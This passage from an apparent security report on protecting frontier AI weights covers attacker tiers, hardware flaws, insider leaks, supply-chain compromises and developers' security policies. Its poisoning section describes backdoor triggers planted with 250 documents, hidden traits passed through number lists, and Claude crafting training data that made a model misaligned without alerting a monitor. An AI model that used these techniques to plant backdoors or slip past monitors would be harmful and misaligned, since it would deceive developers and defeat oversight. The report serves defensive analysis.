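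*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration runs as an ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91-case test suite checks the protocol's logic but skips cryptographic GPU verification. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on a real H100 and on Intel and AMD servers. Even on real hardware, the standard cannot distinguish a legitimate attestation key from one that an attacker has extracted, and the TEE.fail researchers obtained such keys.

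### Which attackers could use these weaknesses

All of these researchers chose their own hardware and faced no guards or security team looking for them. Their results show that weaknesses exist, but not that anyone has used them to steal a frontier model. The access each attack needs suggests roughly where it belongs on RAND's scale.

| Weakness | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Weakest plausible tier |
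|---|---|---|---|
| Data left in GPU memory | A program on the same GPU | Another user's answers | OC2 |
| Container flaw | An account on an unpatched shared service | Control of the host machine | OC2, or OC1 once a working attack is public |
| Copying accelerator memory | Control of another machine's drivers, or physical access | Models of up to 11 gigabytes | OC3 |
| Physical attacks on confidential computing | A visit to the server and control of its software | Attestation keys and a protected machine's memory | OC3 with an insider, otherwise OC4 |

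The attacker tier needed to exploit a shared software flaw changes quickly. A professional research team found the container flaw, but once others knew how it worked, an amateur with a customer account might have used it against any service that had not updated. One discovery could expose many customers at once. A patch protects everybody who installs it, so the tier needed depends heavily on how fast the operator updates its machines.

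The equipment for the physical attacks TEE.fail and DDRop falls within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 attacker. This weakens RAND's 2024 view that probably only large organisations develop the capacity to defeat hardware protections, although RAND mainly had in mind tamper-resistant devices, which are harder targets than an ordinary server processor. An amateur would still lack access to the server room. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain access through data-centre staff or contractors, by tampering with parts before delivery, or by legal compulsion. Using staff or contractors puts the attack in OC3, where RAND places insiders, while the other two routes mostly suit states. Each intrusion exposes only the machines the attacker can physically reach, but software patches will not remove the vulnerability.

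A cloud operator that turned against its customer would combine an insider's access with the resources of a very large company, so it would not fit any one tier. A dishonest employee of the operator is a more likely attacker, and fits OC3. From SL3 upwards, RAND asks developers to confirm that any supplier who could access sensitive material is as secure as they are. A developer that meets SL4 in its own offices but rents servers from an operator with weak controls on its technicians could still lose its weights to an OC3 attacker.

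## Staff access to weights: leaks, prosecutions and expert views

Many of a developer's own researchers have permission to open the weight files, whereas a cloud operator's technician has to work around the developer's defences. How much access researchers need depends on their work. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so every experiment produces a new set. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need to read the numbers it computes as it runs, and sometimes the weights themselves. An engineer debugging a failed training run may want the weights from just before the failure. Evaluators, who test what a finished model can do, can often work from its answers alone, though some fine-tune it first to see how it behaves without its safety training.

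Training also produces copies of the weights, because developers save "checkpoints" at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing. If a 90-day run saved a 2-terabyte checkpoint every day and nobody deleted any, the developer would have 90 copies filling 180 terabytes. The last few would be nearly as capable as the finished model. A thief who stole a checkpoint from before the safety training would not need to remove that training.

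Research teams then add backups and local copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that sensitive material may remain in places such as training checkpoints, experimental code branches and abandoned repositories. From SL2 upwards, RAND asks developers to monitor copies across the organisation and keep them on a limited number of controlled systems, because many other defences depend on knowing where the copies are.

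People who mean no harm cause much of the insider risk. RAND cites a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equal in size to 19 copies of a 2-terabyte model.

### Two leaks of model weights

The March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA is the only leak of a leading model that RAND counted without reservation. Meta had announced the model in February and was giving the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week after the announcement, an anonymous user posted the weights online for anyone to download.

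In the second, more debatable case, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. He described the file as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model.

Both developers had given the weights to people outside the company, so the leaks show that a restricted release depends on the staff of every organisation that receives a copy. They don't show how well a developer can guard a model it keeps to itself. Size also offered little protection. At 16 bits per weight, the largest LLaMA model fills about 130 gigabytes, a fifteenth of the 2-terabyte model used as an example earlier.

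Someone who legitimately receives such a file needs no hacking skill to publish it, and the developer cannot recall it afterwards. Mistral's watermark may have helped trace the copy, but it did not stop anyone from using it.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The public record contains more cases of stolen trade secrets than of stolen weights. RAND cites older corporate cases, including a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential material to China and an American accusation that Huawei used legitimate business relationships to steal secrets. A prominent case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019.

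Prosecutors said Ding began the thefts three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages of confidential information. Prosecutors said it covered the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, and it allegedly included chip designs. The published accounts do not mention any model's weights.

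Ding drew Google's attention by telling investors that he could replicate its supercomputing platform. Poritz (2026) reported in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* that Google learned of the presentation and of the separate company he had started, then cut off his network access and dismissed him at the end of the month. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, nearly two years after they say the thefts began.

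A jury took three hours to convict Ding in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as benefiting the People's Republic of China. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade secret convictions.

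On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

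If the espionage convictions had stood, the Ding case could have served as evidence of a state operation, which would belong in OC4 or above. The August ruling leaves a case about an employee who stole secrets while planning his own business, and RAND puts such people in OC3. Even that tier may overstate his ability. The trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet he took thousands of pages.

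He might not have been able to take model weights the same way. Five thousand pages of plain text is roughly 10 megabytes, which would transfer quickly even under an egress limit strict enough to delay a 2-terabyte model for months.

### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people a developer should authorise to access its weights. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts this number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

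Simple arithmetic helps explain both positions. Suppose that each authorised person has the same small chance q, in a given year, of stealing the weights or of letting someone else use their access. If these chances are independent, the formula for repeated attacks also gives the probability that at least one of n people does so:

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If the developer requires two people to approve every sensitive action, a theft needs at least two dishonest or compromised people. The probability that there are at least two is

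1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1).

Nobody knows the true value of q. The table sets it at 0.1% purely for illustration.

| People with access | Chance of at least one such person in a year | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.04% |
| 300 | 26% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The middle column supports the experts who wanted a drastic cut in access. Cutting it from 300 people to 30 lowers the yearly risk from 26% to 3%, but the risk over ten years is still about 26%.

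Their opponents could answer that when q is small, the result depends almost entirely on n multiplied by q. Vetting and monitoring that made each person ten times less risky would therefore achieve about as much as removing nine people in ten, and the research could continue. However, counting staff is much easier than measuring their honesty, so a developer can be sure that it has reduced n but not that it has reduced q.

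On these figures, two-person approval reduces the risk from 300 authorised people to 3.7%, close to the 3.0% for 30 people acting alone. The real benefit could be larger, because two dishonest employees would also have to find each other. It could be much smaller if approvers routinely approve requests without checking them, or if an outside recruiter targets two people on the same team.

### Using weights without copying them

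RAND suggests a compromise that lets many people use the weights but very few copy them, since most uses do not require "flexible read access to the full weights". From SL3 upwards, authorised staff should access the weights only through software designed to reduce the risk of illegitimate copying.

In such an arrangement, a researcher might ask the system to run a test or fine-tune the model on a particular dataset. The software does this where the weights are stored and returns the result, so the researcher never receives the file. RAND wants the code that touches the weights to offer only simple forms of access and to use as little outside software as possible, since any flaw in it could let someone copy the weights. It also asks for strict control over who may use each interface, with approval by several people and security reviews.

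Two-person approval is already in use. Anthropic listed it with egress limits among the security controls it announced in May 2025, and said it had borrowed the practice from other security-conscious organisations.

The requirements are harder to meet at higher levels. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone at critical points and asks for specialised hardware on every external interface. For SL5, it recommends developing devices modelled on hardware security modules, sealed units that use a secret key on request without revealing it. The AI version would have to store terabytes of data and perform an enormous amount of computation, and RAND said in 2024 that such devices needed more research and development. Outside production use, SL5 also requires data transfer rules that would stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

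These interfaces suit some research better than others. An evaluator who needs a test score loses almost nothing. An interpretability researcher may want billions of intermediate values, and an interface that returns them freely could also leak a lot of information about the weights. Debugging through them is awkward too, because the engineer often doesn't know in advance what to look for.

Someone also has to build and repair the interface, and that person may be able to bypass it. A developer could plausibly have several hundred researchers using the weights and a few dozen administrators able to reach the files. The experts who wanted access cut to the low tens might accept this if they meant only people who could steal the weights, not everyone who works with them. RAND thinks constrained interfaces can significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity, but its SL3 benchmark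 calls for reducing access as well, along with two independent layers of security.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

The 2026 study of know-how by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had 20 participants, including specialists in security engineering, hardware and human espionage. They rated human routes to this know-how as highly feasible for every attacker tier from OC1 to OC5, and workshop participants consistently ranked human espionage as the top threat. In the 2024 scores for weights, by contrast, bribery and extortion were rated infeasible for attackers below OC3.

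The contrast is smaller than it looks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' examples of attacks open to every tier include former employees, exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and tricks played on staff. Most of these depend on the defender's carelessness, and bribery is not among them. According to the study's account of its methods, experts gave each attack a yes-or-no rating, and the team combined these ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. The findings chapter, however, describes ratings from 1 to 5. If the ratings were yes-or-no, a high score means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that each thought it likely to succeed.

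Know-how is easier to take than weights because a developer can keep its weights on a few servers, while a training method may exist in code, design documents, chat messages and the minds of everyone who worked on it. The study's six additions to the 2024 list of attacks reflect this. Two involve former employees and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone through apparently innocent conversation. Three involve watching or listening to people at work, and the sixth is a form of data poisoning.

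Once a developer has closed a departing researcher's accounts and recovered every device, the researcher no longer has the weights, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. But the researcher may remember a valuable training method for years, and may not recognise it as a secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the risk from former employees with a 2025 indictment that matches Ding's. However, prosecutors say that Ding took documents while he still worked at Google, so controls on current staff might have stopped him, though they would not address what a former employee remembers.

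The main defence the study proposes is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that each person knows only some of them. At the second of the study's five levels for protecting know-how, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level introduces formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements. The fourth uses encryption to separate the compartments and makes holidays compulsory, partly because irregularities may surface while the usual person is away. At the fifth, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

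Such rules could greatly hinder a research laboratory, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Copy-resistant interfaces let researchers improve a model without seeing its full weights, but they cannot protect training methods in the same way, because a researcher must know a method to improve it. The study's experts largely agreed that strong protection was costly and necessary against capable attackers, but disagreed about when the benefits justified the costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore let a developer set different targets for weights and know-how, such as the fourth level for weights and the second for know-how.

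AI agents that work with a developer's code and research systems may need much the same permissions as staff. The draft SL5 standard counts models that are misaligned (pursuing goals their developer did not intend) or compromised by an attacker as a distinct insider threat. RAND's tiers are of little use for classifying a developer's own software. Agents that are neither misaligned nor compromised can still cause leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase could reveal restricted work to an employee who lacks permission to see it. Two-person approval may be weaker if both approvers are copies of the same model, because they could share the same flaw.

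### Access does not rise with the attacker's tier

In RAND's full definitions, attackers in OC1 and OC2 and the professional groups in OC3 start with no access to the organisation. OC3 also includes insiders who do have access, such as RAND's example of a senior member of the research team.

A senior researcher can log in with existing permissions, but a state agency has to recruit such a person, place its own candidate or break in, and it may fail. The scale's assumption that an OC4 attacker can do whatever an OC3 attacker can leaves out this difference. An agency can hide its identity while recruiting, which RAND notes makes the approach easier and less risky than many people assume, because an employee may cooperate without knowing whom they are helping.

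It is therefore more informative to ask what a person could do from a given starting position. The table gives a rough answer for a developer that protects its weights well against outsiders.

| Starting position | What still protects the weights | Resources the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with a readable copy | Monitoring and egress limits | No more than an OC1 attacker has |
| Employee who can use the weights only through an interface | The interface and the second approver | Those of a skilled professional, or an accomplice |
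| Former employee with no remaining access | All the defences against outsiders | The same as any outsider |
| State agency with no one inside | All the defences against outsiders, plus staff vetting | Those of OC4 or OC5 |

An employee with a readable copy of the weights still counts as OC3. That label can mislead a developer into preparing for a crime syndicate when the main threat is a resentful colleague with a portable drive. Better defences against hacking would do little to stop that colleague. An interface that prevents copying would do more, because the colleague could no longer take the weights without technical skill. Yet some companies exclude certain insiders from the threats they commit to stopping.

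Public cases cannot show how often insiders steal weights. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone put the files online, and Ding's theft because he advertised what he could build. An employee who quietly passed a model to one buyer would leave outsiders no such sign. If developers and investigators discovered one in ten of these quiet thefts, each known case would represent about ten thefts, and at one in a hundred it would represent about a hundred. But no such theft is known, so there is no count to multiply, and the true number could be zero.

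Governments have failed to catch insiders for long periods despite having more reason to look for them. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from within the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Cuba recruited her because she opposed American policy in Central America.

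## Compromise of training pipelines: incidents and poisoning experiments

An attacker can compromise a training pipeline without recruiting an insider if the company installs the attacker's software or trains on the attacker's data. Training pipelines take in a lot of outside software and data. Developers collect text from the public web, buy more from commercial suppliers, and filter it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then fine-tune the model, often on examples from outside contractors, to make it helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The finished checkpoint reflects what the model learned in both stages. Outside software runs at every stage, and much of it is free packages that engineers download from public registries.

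Malicious software in the pipeline can steal the weights or, more often, the passwords and keys that give access to them. Tampering changes how the model behaves without exposing the weights, so a developer could keep them secret and still be unable to trust the model.

### Malicious software in shared packages

In 2022, attackers got a malicious package into the pre-release version of PyTorch, a free toolkit for building and training models. According to RAND, the package took sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Other attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies used, which let them compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. RAND classifies the Ray attacks as deliberate supply-chain compromise, although exploiting existing flaws seems to fit its other machine-learning software vector better. The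 classification hardly affects the attacker tier, since RAND's experts thought both vectors were feasible from OC2 upwards.

More recent compromises have spread much further. In November 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 got into npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The security company Datadog counted 796 compromised packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The program stole credentials and copied them to public GitHub pages. It did not specifically target AI developers. The download figure doesn't show how many machines were infected, because one machine may download a package many times.

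The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI services, came closer to frontier developers. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that two malicious releases appeared on 24 March on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, which later quarantined the project. The releases collected cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other machines. Datadog linked them to a wider campaign that began on 19 March with Trivy, a security scanner. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that packages like LiteLLM are valuable targets because they keep the keys to many services in one place.

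The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for only about 40 minutes, but the campaign had already been collecting data for days. In an analysis published in August, the security company SOCRadar found records from more than 2,500 organisations, including about 434,000 files from systems that automatically test and build software. About 95% of the organisations were in the data before the LiteLLM releases came out, so removing LiteLLM promptly would not have undone their exposure. An organisation could also receive LiteLLM without choosing it, because other AI frameworks install it automatically.

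One of the victims was Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to major AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Hartman (2026) described Mercor in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* as the first victim to confirm a breach tied to LiteLLM. Mercor said it was one of thousands of victims, according to teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, which lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Mercor's customers. SOCRadar's timeline suggests that many of those victims may have lost data in earlier stages of the campaign, not through LiteLLM.

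Nobody appears to have publicly linked these package compromises to a theft of frontier weights. Credentials are much easier to steal than weights, because a file of keys is small enough to pass through even a tight egress limit. The thief would still have to use the keys to reach the weights and then get the weights out. How much a compromised package helps therefore depends on what the keys open. A key that works only on a test system may be useless, but a key to a store of old checkpoints could be nearly enough to steal those weights.

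### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to describe data poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. If an attacker needs a share s of a training set with D tokens, and each poisoned document has L tokens, the number of documents required is

N = s × D / L.

If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, a figure from earlier research, a training set of 260 billion tokens would require about 155,000 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each. The number would rise with the training set's size, so large models would be harder to poison.

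Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

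If 250 documents are still enough at larger scales, poisoning becomes easier as developers collect more data, because attackers have more places to plant them. That is a long extrapolation, since DeepSeek trained V3 on about 57 times as many tokens as the experiment used for its largest model. Training a model to do something more complicated than produce gibberish may also take more documents.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish behaviour would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product. In a separate test, they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data. The behaviour slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Earlier studies of persistence had conflicting results or used models only loosely similar to frontier ones.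 The 250-document result therefore shows that a small amount of web data can affect a pretrained model, but whether the effect would last into a finished model remains unproven.

The team also poisoned fine-tuning data, this time to teach a harmful behaviour. It trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with dangerous requests whenever a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the Llama model refused dangerous requests and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one, so ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. However, an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the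 web.

### When clean data or a monitor gives false comfort

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to dilute poisoned data. In some conditions, clean data makes poisoning work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on those lists and asked it ordinary questions that mentioned Michael.

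| Fine-tuning data | Answers in German when the prompt mentioned Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The model trained on the mixture kept answering in English for other names. Clarke and colleagues propose that a model trained only on poisoned lists learns to associate the hidden trait with the number task, because nothing in its training data shows whether the trait belongs to the task or to the name. The clean lists involve the same task without the trait, so only the name can explain it.

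The team saw a similar but weaker effect with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on how its work was graded, under instructions that asked it to cheat. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same instructions, about as often as the original model. Adding clean examples to the training raised that rate to 15.7%, while the rate under normal instructions stayed the same.

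These experiments fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, plus a small image classifier, so they don't show that the effect occurs in pretraining or in frontier models. Poison also doesn't always need clean data, since in one run the smaller language model learned the German trait from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. A developer who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it, and sees nothing odd, may be missing an effect that appears only when the batch is combined with the rest of the training set.

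Inspecting training data also has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude for training examples that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The researchers call the setup deliberately one-sided. Claude could practise against the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. An outside attacker would usually have to guess what the monitor looks for, but one who had stolen a copy could practise against it much as Claude did. Developers therefore have good reason to guard their monitors and to notice when one source keeps submitting rejected data.

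Even a perfect monitor might not stop poison with no visible content, such as the number lists. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, summarises a 2026 result in which such hidden traits survived idealised filters and passed between different base models. The earlier work that Clarke and colleagues built on had found that traits passed only when the model writing the data and the model learning from it started out identical.

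### Whether tampering belongs in a weight-security standard

RAND left data poisoning out of its 2024 report because it considered poisoning unlikely to be part of a theft, but it acknowledged that a model's integrity matters in its own right. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. It lists a model's inputs among the assets to protect because someone could use them to poison the model.

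Much of this difference comes from the kind of developer each document is written for. The SL5 draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models would do security engineering and write research code. A poisoned model could then sabotage the research or help leak the weights. RAND allows for something similar when a company uses a model to guard its network. Both documents therefore treat tampering as a possible route to theft, but they differ on whether it is common enough to plan for. The draft also considers rival states, and a state that only wants to hold a competitor back doesn't need to steal anything.

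The choice of scope changes what a security level promises. T, the decisive tier of the whole system, has so far meant the weakest tier that could steal the weights. Tampering needs a value of its own, calculated over the chains of attack that end in an altered model. If a standard covers both, the system is only as strong as the lower of the two:

T(both) = min[ T(theft), T(tampering) ].

Suppose a developer's defences prevent theft by attackers below OC5, but an OC2 attacker could plausibly poison its training data. Under RAND's scope, which covers only theft, the decisive tier is OC5 and the developer could claim SL4. Under the wider scope, which also covers poisoning, the decisive tier is OC2 and the developer could claim only SL1.

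Several of the best defences against theft do not raise T(tampering). The 250 documents in the pretraining experiment total about 420,000 tokens, or less than 2 megabytes of text. Because they enter the developer's systems rather than leave them, neither the size of the weights nor an egress limit blocks them.

A wider scope costs more, and the SL5 draft doesn't require every developer to adopt all of it. Under the draft, the choice of government building rules can depend on whether a developer is mainly worried about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen know-how.

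### Defences and how well they work

The SL5 draft allows only software that the developer has tested, approved and signed to run in the enclaves that hold the weights. Researchers may not write and run code interactively there. Elsewhere on the isolated network, unreviewed code can run in confined machines, because research would otherwise be very slow. A rule like the one for enclaves would probably have kept the malicious LiteLLM releases away from the weights, because hardly anyone could test and approve a new release in 40 minutes. It would have given less protection to the build systems outside the enclaves, where the campaign collected most of its files.

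Waiting to install updates can leave systems exposed to known flaws. The container flaw described earlier put services at risk until their operators installed Nvidia's fix, and flaws in accelerator drivers need to be patched just as quickly. A developer needs to hold back new features while installing security fixes promptly, which is difficult when one release contains both.

A digital signature on a package shows whose key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. That helps against a swapped file, but an attacker who takes over a project's release process may be able to publish malware with a valid signature. Signed checkpoints have a similar limit. Checking the signature reveals whether anyone without access to the signing key, including a dishonest employee, has edited or replaced the weight file in storage, but not whether training data poisoned the model before it was signed.

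**Provenance records** show where each dataset came from, who handled it and which models trained on it. They can't reveal poison, because a record can correctly name a website without showing who edited the page. They are more useful after an incident. When Mercor announced its breach, a customer with good records could have found every model trained on Mercor's data and compared the files with earlier copies. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the records should also list what each dataset was mixed with. The case for provenance records rests mostly on reasoning like this, because none of the poisoning experiments measured how much they help.

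**Data screening.** The SL5 draft requires all outside data to wait in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until automated checks clear it. People review what the checks flag, or a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and list the problem as an open question.

Random human checks would not fill the gap. A training set of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents of the length used in the pretraining experiment, so 250 poisoned documents would be one in 619,000. Reviewers who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of coming across at least one. For a 50% chance, they would have to read about 430,000. They would also have to recognise the poison, which is easy if it is gibberish but not if it is a list of numbers.

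Automated filters can still make poisoning harder. If a filter removed 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker would need to get about 25,000 into the collected data for 250 to remain, and that many related documents should be easier to notice. Timing also favors defenders because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to commit to the poison before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. A developer that keeps its training data can search it again when better detection methods become available.

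### Which attackers could do it

TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM campaign, looks like an OC3 attacker, judging by public descriptions of its methods and the extortion that followed. RAND's experts had rated deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain at 4 out of 5 for that tier, and the campaign supports that rating for initial access. But the campaign affected whoever happened to use the compromised packages. An attacker who wants one company's weights has to compromise something that company uses, find credentials that lead to the weights, and move terabytes of data out undetected. An OC3 attacker could plausibly do that to a developer with loose controls on its build systems, but stealing weights from a developer with isolated enclaves and tight egress limits would more likely take an OC4 attacker.

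An OC1 attacker can try to poison the public web, since anyone can put 250 documents online. But the attacker can't make a developer collect them or stop later training from weakening their effect. Web pages are also a poor way to target one company, because every developer that collects them gets the same poison. RAND's experts didn't score poisoning, so any tier for a successful attack is a guess. Making a useful change to a particular frontier model without being noticed probably requires knowledge of its developer's data, filters and tests, which suggests an OC4 attacker or an OC3 insider.

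Fine-tuning data may be easier to poison for an attacker with a particular target. The sets are smaller, they come late in training, and they pass through suppliers whose security the developer doesn't control. None of the reports on Mercor suggests that anyone altered its data, but an intruder who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to change them. The SL5 draft tells developers to look into "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers", and the Mercor case supports that advice. An AI company bought data from Mercor, Mercor used LiteLLM, and the campaign that reached LiteLLM had started five days earlier with an attack on a security scanner.

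## Which attackers published frameworks say they defend against

Many leading AI developers publish policies on how they will protect models with dangerous capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies indicate which attackers a developer plans for, but outsiders can do little to check whether the defences would work.

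### What four developers promise

Anthropic published the most specific list of attackers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic promised protection only against "basic" insider risk, meaning employees without access to the systems that process the weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under the standard.

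RAND's OC3 tier includes criminal groups and insiders. ASL-3 covers the criminal groups but not the insiders best placed to steal the weights, so ASL-3 falls between SL2 and SL3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It goes further only in its industry-wide recommendations, which call for security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the latter, developers should also restrict malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argues, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, that a developer that slowed down to add protections would fall behind less responsible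 rivals. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) ties its security levels to RAND's, adopting the goals for each level but not the specific defences RAND lists. For models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

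For weapons, Google DeepMind justifies its recommended level by arguing that the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal it. This assumes that the thief will also be the user. A criminal group could steal the model and sell it, or an insider could post it online, as someone did with LLaMA. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects society to adapt after a theft and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. A recommended level therefore reflects tradeoffs, and readers can't infer from it who is likely to attack.

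Google DeepMind can also accept less than the recommended level if, for example, its security matches what others apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes Security Level 2+ but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The update partly answers Nevo's 2025 objection that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

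OpenAI doesn't name an attacker tier. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* refers to "external and internal adversaries" and lists practices required for models with "High" capability, such as strict access limits, multi-person approval of critical infrastructure changes and round-the-clock monitoring. Nevo's claim that OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures at all is too harsh, but the list doesn't specify whether these practices should stop a crime syndicate or an intelligence agency. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds encryption of the weights and staff screening, again without a tier.

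OpenAI's commitments were changing in the second half of 2026. In August, the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, and a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

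A fourth developer, xAI, said in its August 2025 risk management framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

| Developer | Attackers it plans to stop | Attackers excluded or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies, untargeted state programmes, insiders without access to weight systems | States that target the company; sophisticated insiders |
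| Google DeepMind | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups; stronger attackers once models speed up or automate AI research | States, for models that are dangerous only through misuse |
| OpenAI | "External and internal adversaries" | No tier named |
| xAI (2025) | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication |

None of the four frameworks includes a promise to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Anthropic comes closest to addressing one, with a plan to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

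### How the policies treat the five surfaces

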